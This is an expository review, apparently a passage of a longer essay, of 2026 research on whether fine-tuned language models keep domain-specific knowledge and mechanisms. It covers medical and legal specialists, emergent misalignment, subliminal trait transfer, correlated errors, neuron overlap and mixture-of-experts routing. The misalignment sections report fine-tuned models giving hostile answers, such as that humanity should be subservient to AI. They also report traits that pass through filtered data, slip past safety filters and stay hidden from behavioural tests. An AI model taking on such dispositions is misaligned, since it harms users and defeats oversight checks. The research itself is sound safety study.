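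Repairing a fine-tuned model can restore its general scores without showing that its original knowledge survived. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small extra network to models whose general ability fine-tuning appeared to have damaged. The network corrected the models' answers to general questions while the fine-tuned weights stayed fixed. On average, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' general scores and kept 99.5% of their pre-repair scores in their specialised domains. But the researchers trained the extra network, which has about 10 million parameters, on general questions with correct answers, so it may have supplied some of the ability itself. Attaching it to a model that never had the ability would show how much it supplied.

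### A medical model and its general counterpart

Even if fine-tuning often leaves old knowledge in place, it may add less new knowledge than a product's name suggests. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. Given extracts from patients' records, both models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options and, in a separate task, decide whether a word was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

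The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The general model was better at spotting jargon, 58.8% to 53.1%, and that difference is statistically significant. Neither model was good at this task, since guessing would score 50%.

The errors suggest that fine-tuning changed the medical model's threshold for labelling a word as jargon more than it changed the model's knowledge. The two models disagreed about 565 words, and the medical model labelled 563 of them as jargon. It was wrong about 367 of these, including "tablet" and "addiction". It was also more confident than its accuracy justified.

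Keng and Sun then measured how much each part of the network contributed directly to the answer. The same four parts were the most accurate at choosing definitions in both models. Switching off the twenty most accurate parts reduced both models to chance accuracy, and switching off the twenty identified in one model had almost the same effect on the other. The medical training seemed to have strengthened some parts that favoured the answer "jargon" without changing where the knowledge was stored. Adjusting only the strength of each part's contribution raised the medical model's score at spotting jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, but lowered the general model's score by a point.

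Some of these parts also worked outside medicine. Nine ranked among the best in the general model at spotting jargon in both patients' records and materials science papers, but not at answering ordinary reading questions. One scored 76.9% on materials science by itself, compared with 73.9% for the whole model, but only 56.2% on medicine. The model seems to have some general ability to recognise technical terms.

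The method measures only direct contributions, so medical training could still have reorganised how the parts influence one another. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models, the weak results might also be due to UltraMedical's particular training data. Keng and Sun tried to train a medical version under controlled conditions, but couldn't produce one good enough to test.

### Legal training that improved mathematics

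Training in one domain can also make a model better at others. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three models for Chinese law built from general Qwen3 base models. Training began with about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 60% of them legal, and continued with 500,000 worked examples, some of them general. It ended with reinforcement learning on legal tasks alone, such as reciting statutes, predicting judgments and drafting court documents. The table shows how the largest model, with 8 billion weights, did on tests outside law.

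| Training | School maths | Competition maths | Chinese exams in many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.0 | 60.6 | 69.28 |
| Legal text, then worked examples | 83.7 | 65.6 | 65.04 |
| The same, then legal reinforcement learning | 85.9 | 73.2 | 70.65 |

Reinforcement learning on law raised the competition maths score by 7.6 points. Li and colleagues think that law and mathematics both depend on careful reasoning in several steps, so practice in one helps with the other. Fodor's horizontal faculties, which work on every subject, would produce this result. Alternatively, the training may have made the model better at finishing its reasoning and stating an answer, which helps in any exam.

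There is no score for the base model before this training, so the gains are only over the previous stage. In the Chinese exams, much of the improvement recovered marks lost after the legal text was added. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, did not recover in the same way. Adding the legal text had lowered its school maths score from 62.62 to 48.98, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 49.58. Li and colleagues suggest that a small network has too little room for both kinds of knowledge. If so, the model has lost some of its maths knowledge, but the scores could be the same if it still had that knowledge and could not access it.

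### General models against a legal specialist

Li and colleagues also gave leading general models the same legal questions from JEC-QA, which is drawn from China's national legal qualification exam, and LexEval, which covers six kinds of legal ability.

| Model | LexEval | JEC-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 60.06 | 44.61 |
| LegalOne-8B (legal) | 71.19 | 62.36 |
| GPT-5 (general) | 71.78 | 59.35 |
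| Kimi-K2-thinking (general) | 72.81 | 65.34 |

The small LegalOne model, which is specialised for law, scored almost 18 points higher on the legal exam than the general version of the same size. It roughly matched GPT-5 and came close to Kimi-K2-thinking, a general model with about a trillion weights. LegalOne's developers ran these tests themselves, and stronger general models have since come out. LegalOne is also a research model for one country's law, and a commercial product with a good search tool might do better or worse against general models.

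Kimi-K2-thinking, which is not a legal model, scored higher on law than LegalOne, so LegalOne's high score may not require a special legal mechanism. Extra legal text also helped larger models less. Adding it before the worked examples raised the exam score by 13.5 points for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 7.8 points for the one with 4 billion and 3.8 points for the one with 8 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent with larger base models already containing more legal knowledge.

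## Experiments on dispositions that spread beyond one domain

Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions as well as its skills. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or flattery, so it can extend beyond one subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. If narrow training has such wide effects, a model fine-tuned on bad contract reviews might give worse advice on every subject.

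### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code that attackers could exploit (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). According to Nature Asia, GPT-4o rarely wrote such code before the fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterward. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for philosophical reflections, its answers included the claim that humanity should be subservient to AI.

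Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how harmless and well-intentioned it was, and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. On eight questions the researchers had selected, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of 48 questions, which they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, so the result depended heavily on the choice of questions.

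The most informative part of the study is a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. Models trained on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't produce it either. Since the code was nearly identical in the harmful and educational versions, the code alone can't explain the effect. The replies differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was sabotaging a user in the harmful version and helping a teacher in the educational one.

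### Which domains spread

Bad legal advice has a similar effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, with 5,400 examples for each domain. They then asked the models the eight questions from the original study. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

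| Model | Trained on bad medical advice | Trained on bad legal advice | Trained on bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.92 | 23.75 | 27.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.74 | 21.25 | 26.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50 | 16.67 | 18.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00 | 25.42 | 27.08 |

Copies trained on good advice in the same domains gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. Misalignment spread most from security in Llama and Qwen, and from medicine in both Gemma models. Each figure is based on about 240 answers to the same eight questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

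Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect mostly did not appear in open-weight models, and another by Drake and Eberstadt in which it depended on the fine-tuning method.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment beyond the training domain even when the training data is not harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. In all four domains, misalignment increased as the training answers became less plausible to the original model.

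Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent news events. Some training sets had the model assert the false version, while others described a whole world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to represent the false version as true instead of asserting something it still represented internally as false. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each of these data sets, although it caught most of the openly harmful advice the researchers used for comparison.

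This could affect a law firm that retrains its reviewer after a change in the law. The new rule is true, but it contradicts what the base model learned in pretraining, and nothing in the weights distinguishes a true correction from a false one. However, the experiments used false facts, so the risk from true updates is still conjecture.

Ordinary text seems much less likely to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features they had linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. They reported that language models had generated every data set then known to produce the effect. The published rates therefore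 show how far a disposition can spread when training data is chosen for that purpose, but they are little evidence of how often a normal commercial fine-tune would spread one.

### Directions that exist before the training

One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and training on bad advice shifts that representation. Since the model uses it for every subject, the shift affects its answers on all of them. This would also explain the educational control, because a request from a teacher gives an innocent reason for the insecure code. A competing explanation is that training changes many weights to suit the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

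Nadaf tested these explanations in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At each point in a text, every layer of this model passes on 5,120 numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model write an answer and then ran that answer through it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker.

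Nadaf summarised the differences in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) by four directions. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. Four random directions out of 5,120 would overlap by about:

4 / 5,120 = 0.00078

The measured overlap was 657 times that. About 82% of the shared set of directions lay outside a similar set for writing style, so the directions did not just reflect style.

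Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This lowered the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% at successively greater strengths. Adding a random direction had no effect.

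This is good evidence that the training used something already in the model, but the removal was imprecise. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have blocked its ability to play a bad adviser. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may sustain the disposition once it has formed.

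The experiment also did not reproduce the original control result in the model's written answers. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step would change the probabilities of good and bad answers, separated the two in the expected direction. But the difference was small, and harmless chat data pushed the model slightly further in the same direction than insecure code did.

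Vetter and colleagues found independent support in other models. When they strengthened a single internal feature in a copy of Gemma 3 27B that had received no harmful training, 62% of its answers were misaligned, a higher share than in any of their fine-tuning runs.

According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the broad change because the training algorithm reaches it more easily than a narrow one. Nadaf's experiment suggests that this is because the model already has directions for a shift towards a reckless speaker, which makes bad medical advice more likely. A narrow change would presumably also require some way to confine the recklessness to medical questions. In Fodor's terms, these directions look horizontal, because the same internal pattern operates whatever the subject.

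### A changed disposition with unchanged knowledge

A model's disposition can change sharply while its knowledge stays much the same. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on the insecure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100, but none of the four models had a statistically detectable drop in its score on 228 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test also used in OffTopicEval.

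Costa and Vicente also had each model answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. A system prompt for a contract reviewer also assigns the model a character, so a change that appears across 100 characters could plausibly affect that one too. Much of the shift came from fine-tuning of any kind, since secure code also raised the rate, so comparing the insecure-code model only with the original would overstate the effect of insecure code.

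The separation between disposition and knowledge limits what these experiments can show about domain specificity. If the contract reviewer and the symptom checker both became reckless after the same change, that would show that they share whatever makes a model reckless, but not that they use the same machinery to interpret an indemnity clause and a fever.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger way for dispositions to spread, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask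 it to name its favourite animal. The student often names cats, although its training data mentioned no animals.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Let t be a small change in the weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that records how the model's outputs respond to small changes in each weight. On any prompt, even a request for numbers, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jt. A student that starts from the original weights and trains to close this gap changes its own weights by:

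s = ηJᵀJt

Here η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

t · s = η|Jt|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it. If the two models start from different weights, they have different matrices and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't establish how strong the resulting trait will be.

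Companies often use one model's output to train another. If a firm trained a new service on text from its contract-review service, and both used the same base model, the new service could pick up an unwanted disposition even if the firm had removed every visible sign of it from the text.

### Teachers and students with different base models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student's common origin matters. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights, that its developers had trained with different random starting weights or a different order of pretraining data. A run counted as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the comparison students, which had no biased teacher.

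| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that shared ones are required. But the typical gain was more than forty times as large when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, as two services built on one foundation model do. The contrast was weaker in OLMo, another small model, where the median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student came from the same model and 2.5 when they had different starting weights and pretraining text.

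The advantage disappeared under another training method, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished lists. Students then acquired the preference about as well from other models as from their own. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded the names from training, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia to a larger version, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

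### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adapters. A Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it learned from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 1.0% with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

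The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student had trained under Qwen's standard prompt. When Nief and colleagues replaced it with one that called the model ChatGPT, the figure fell from 50.4% to 19.9%, and with an empty prompt it fell to 12.9%. Switching off the adapter only where the word "Qwen" occurred in the prompt removed most of the effect. When services differ mainly in their prompts, a trait acquired under one service's prompt might therefore hardly show under another's.

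*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. Nief and colleagues considered it an artefact, but this paper proposes a mechanism in which the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and the student learns nearly the same direction from the numbers. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the transfer. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the numbers usually have little effect on an unrelated model.

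Experiments soon contradicted the claim that the effect needs adapters. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Lawrence Feng (2026) obtained it in July at every rank and with full fine-tuning, after changing the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) and the amount of data. Tang and colleagues also obtained it with full fine-tuning. Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too strong, but it is sensitive to prompts and settings, and a company could easily train one service on another's output without any visible transfer.

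### Repeated transfer and related traits

A trait can persist through several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on numbers the first model had generated. They repeated this for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy on the latest student's numbers. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the original teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three chains partly because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might retain less of the preference.

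When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with owls on every question. The researchers then added one such student's shift to the untreated model, which began to mention owls even without the standard prompt. A test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait. The absence of owls from the students' answers was weak evidence that they lacked the trait, just as a refusal to answer a medical question is weak evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge.

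Students can also acquire traits other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how each teacher changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as different colours. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, relative to their starting probabilities. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise green more than emerald. Related traits tended to rise together, so someone who checks a new service only for its teacher's disposition might miss a related one. All the teachers and students in the study came from the same base model, and nearly all of this work tests harmless preferences, such as for animals or colours, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to honesty or caution.

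### Whether related models make the same mistakes

Services with a common origin may also share errors, which matters when one of them checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, but this baseline is low because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

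Models with a common origin agreed more on their errors. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built from the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the average agreement was 42.3%, and having the same developer was associated with another 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture with another 7.6. But accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

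*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) makes it possible to compare copies with merely similar models. It asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and the errors in answers from two different models had one of 0.591. If every pair of answers has the same correlation, ρ (rho), then averaging n answers is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

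n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two answers from one model therefore count as about 1.05 independent answers, and two from different models as about 1.26. On a task like this, another copy of the same model would add very little as the law firm's second reader, and a different model only somewhat more. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, so the clearest loss of independence came from using the same model twice.

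Some of these correlations have more ordinary causes than a shared mechanism. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But an event that surprises all forecasters gives them errors in the same direction, however they work.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small Llama model. Correcting for guessing left only a marginal pattern, which Ali traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

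## Evidence from inside the network

Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, but researchers who have a model's weights can look for the mechanism itself. They can record which neurons matter when the model answers a legal question and a medical one, interfere with some of them, and see which answers change.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used this approach to investigate whether language models handle different kinds of tasks in different parts of the network, as the human brain does. Neuroscientists have found largely separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about other people, and reasoning about physical objects. The researchers collected 46 tasks from these four domains and gave them to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

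### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Each task consists of paired prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. One arithmetic pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In a social pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels.

To find out whether a neuron matters, a researcher could run the model on one prompt, give that neuron the activation it has on the other prompt, and check whether the answer changes. These models have more than a million neurons each, so testing them one by one would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

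score = (activation on original prompt − activation on altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would rise if the neuron's activation rose slightly. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. Another neuron's activation might differ just as much between the two prompts, but if the model doesn't use that neuron to choose the verb, its gradient is zero and so is its score.

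### How many neurons the tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. If addition and Python loops each had 1,000 neurons and shared 200, the two sets would contain 1,800 different neurons, and the overlap would be 200 / 1,800, or 11.1%. One of the paper's charts rescales the overlaps to make them easier to read, but the published averages are not rescaled.

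The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. With sets of 1,000 neurons, that would mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than chance would produce, since two random sets of that size would have about one in common. Part of that excess may arise because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

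Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which alone could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues had a program sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone, and the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by the meaning of their wording scored 0.39 at best. They also tested GPT-2, a small early model that could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Its neuron overlap separated the language tasks from the reasoning tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The divisions among kinds of reasoning therefore seem to come from solving the problems and not just from reading them.

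### What happens when researchers interfere

The scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues tested the neurons directly. They changed the activations of the highest-scoring neurons for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the results for each domain, averaged over the six models.

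| Domain of the changed neurons | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social reasoning is the weakest case, because the difference between its two accuracy figures could be due to chance.

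These losses are larger than disabling the neurons would cause. The researchers gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the altered prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the neurons to zero instead, Qwen2.5-32B lost 6.2 points within formal reasoning, compared with 32.9 with swapped activations, and 1.5 points within social reasoning, compared with 5.6. Losses in other domains were still smaller, but the model retained most of its performance without any one task's top neurons.

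The choice of 0.1% also affects how divided the models look. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). Some of this narrowing is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets. But swapping the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B also lowered scores in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 43.0 in the same domain. The separation is real among the few neurons with the strongest effects, but it fades as more neurons are included.

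### Kinds of thinking and lines of work

The four domains are kinds of thinking, but companies divide their services by trade. To review the hospital's insulin agreement, a model has to parse long clauses, work out a cap on damages, consider what the seller is trying to avoid, and know that an unrefrigerated van gets warm. A symptom checker has to understand a patient's description, calculate a dose from body weight, notice that a parent is frightened, and reason about swelling that presses on an airway. Both services would probably use all four groups of neurons. This is an inference, because none of the 46 tasks was legal or medical.

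Formal reasoning also fits Fodor's idea of a domain awkwardly. One of the tasks is to work out what follows from statements about chefs, doctors and writers, and it would work as well with any other nouns. In Margolis and Laurence's terms, that is a narrow function applied to any subject, much like modus ponens. Physical and social reasoning are closer to Fodor's idea, since they are about objects and people.

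Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, compared law and medicine directly. They gave seven open-weight models three legal tests (covering Chinese, American and Swiss law), a medical test, and tests of school maths, physical common sense and translation. They ranked neurons by a similar method and kept the top 0.5% for each test. In five of the seven models, the neurons for the legal tests overlapped substantially with those for the medical test. In four of those five, they also overlapped with the neurons for physical common sense, and in the fifth, GPT-OSS-20B, with those for school maths. This supports the inference that legal and medical services would share much of their machinery.

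The share of selected neurons that were important for all seven tests varied widely between models. It was 37% in Llama-3.1-8B (2,055 of 5,570), 14% in Gemma-3-12B and zero in GPT-OSS-20B. How separate two services are inside the network could therefore depend on which model they are built on.

Onami and colleagues then set aside the neurons common to all seven tests and silenced the rest of one test's neurons. In every model, this lowered the score mainly on that test. They conclude that models contain task-specific neurons, but the result is poor evidence for a general legal faculty. Swiss law questions did not depend much on the remaining neurons for Chinese law, so these neurons seem specific to one test, with its own language and format, more than to law in general. In three models, silencing the full set of neurons for one legal test tended to lower the scores on the other two, but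 only weakly.

The silencing results are also less reliable than the overlaps. Silencing often brought multiple-choice scores close to zero, well below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Even silencing random neurons, which the researchers intended as a harmless comparison, raised Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 39.8% to 7.4%.

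The two studies also examined different parts of the network. Han and colleagues examined only the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, and only at the last position in the prompt. Onami and colleagues included attention, the part of a layer that carries information from one word to another, and found many of the influential units in Llama-3.1-8B there. Studying only the feed-forward neurons could therefore miss components that legal and medical tasks share, or components that keep the two separate.

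*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that some neurons whose activity predicts that a model is making things up about law predict the same for science, most clearly in Mistral-7B. The paper suggests that such neurons may be organised by type of reasoning, since lawyers and scientists both apply general rules to particular facts. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, but it would fit the divisions Han and colleagues found.

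### Models with built-in experts

Some language models have divisions that anyone can see in the design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. The router gives every expert a score, and the layer adds up the outputs of the chosen ones in proportion to their scores:

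output = w₁ × (output of expert 1) + … + w₈ × (output of expert 8)

The weights w₁ to w₈ add up to 1 in this model.

Developers don't usually assign subjects such as law or medicine to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, although some have deliberately trained experts separately. The router and the experts usually learn together from the same mixed text. Developers also commonly penalise the router for relying too heavily on any one expert, which works against specialisation.

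In April 2026, Do, Le and Tran looked for specialised experts in ten mixture-of-experts models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters (*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*). For each model, they identified the words in maths questions that most affected its predictions, then found the expert that the router used most for those words compared with common ones. When they tripled the weight given to that expert, all ten models scored higher on a sample of maths questions, by 3% to 45%. They concluded that every model had at least one maths expert.

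However, an expert is specific to maths only if strengthening it does little for other subjects, and their main experiments don't test that. Some of the gains may also have another cause. In chemistry, strengthening a group of experts raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 50.2% to 79.2%. But fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and a method that strengthens experts associated with general reasoning raised it to 78.0%. Since three such different methods had nearly the same effect, the original score was probably low for a reason unrelated to chemistry, such as unfinished answers.

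Chen, Wang and colleagues had already run the missing comparison in *Ban&Pick* (September 2025). They listed the experts that the router used unusually often for mathematics, code or general reasoning, and removed them one at a time. Most removals barely changed the model's predictions, but a few changed them a lot. The researchers then made the router use these few key experts whenever those experts had narrowly missed selection. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

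| Experts strengthened | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67 | 95.20 | 65.66 | 91.75 | 71.34 |
| Maths | 85.33 | 96.60 | 65.15 | 91.50 | 71.95 |
| Code | 81.33 | 95.00 | 65.66 | 94.25 | 75.61 |
| General | 82.00 | 95.20 | 69.19 | 91.75 | 72.56 |

The maths experts helped mainly with maths and the code experts mainly with code, which is much better evidence of specialisation than a gain in one subject alone. Chen and colleagues also note that the general experts improved scores on one maths test, AIME, and one code test, HumanEval+, and suggest that these experts contribute reasoning that transfers between subjects. But the AIME gain was two more correct answers out of 150, and the HumanEval+ gain was two more problems out of 164. Scores on the other maths and code tests didn't change.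 The general experts did add nearly two points on a Chinese exam covering 52 subjects and on a test of following instructions, so they may well help widely, but the evidence that they help with maths and code is weak.

Other researchers have doubted that experts specialise by subject. Some found that routers respond mostly to particular words, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two sides in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, which examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. For each type of text, including medicine, maths and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most.

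Zhou and colleagues found that two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of the neurons selected for them, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Han and colleagues, who divided the number of shared neurons by the combined total instead of the size of one set. Only 28% to 40% of the neurons selected for one type of text were exclusive to it. Medicine, for example, has neurons that code does not use much, but they are in experts that also contain neurons for other domains. A medical service would therefore share all its experts with other services, and its neurons would be scattered among theirs. Zhou and colleagues did not test law.

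The form of a task mattered as well as its subject. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed from multiple choice to free writing, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only about 35%. A contract-review service that returns risk ratings and one that writes long comments may therefore differ internally more than their shared name suggests.

Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of models as their developers trained them into assistants. The first round of training on example answers changed the ranking of neurons somewhat, but later rounds left it almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. A model fine-tuned from a finished assistant would probably keep most of its internal organisation. This too is an inference, since the training they studied was general, not specific to one trade, but it agrees with Keng and Sun's finding that a medical model and its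 general counterpart relied on the same parts to choose definitions.

### Whether the groups are modules

Selective damage, one of the signs Fodor associated with modules, shows which neurons a task needs. It doesn't show that those neurons are encapsulated, because they may still use information from the rest of the network. A clinic that loses its only pharmacist can't fill prescriptions, even if the pharmacist consulted every other department. To show encapsulation, a researcher would have to find a group of neurons whose output stays the same even when relevant information is available elsewhere in the network, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

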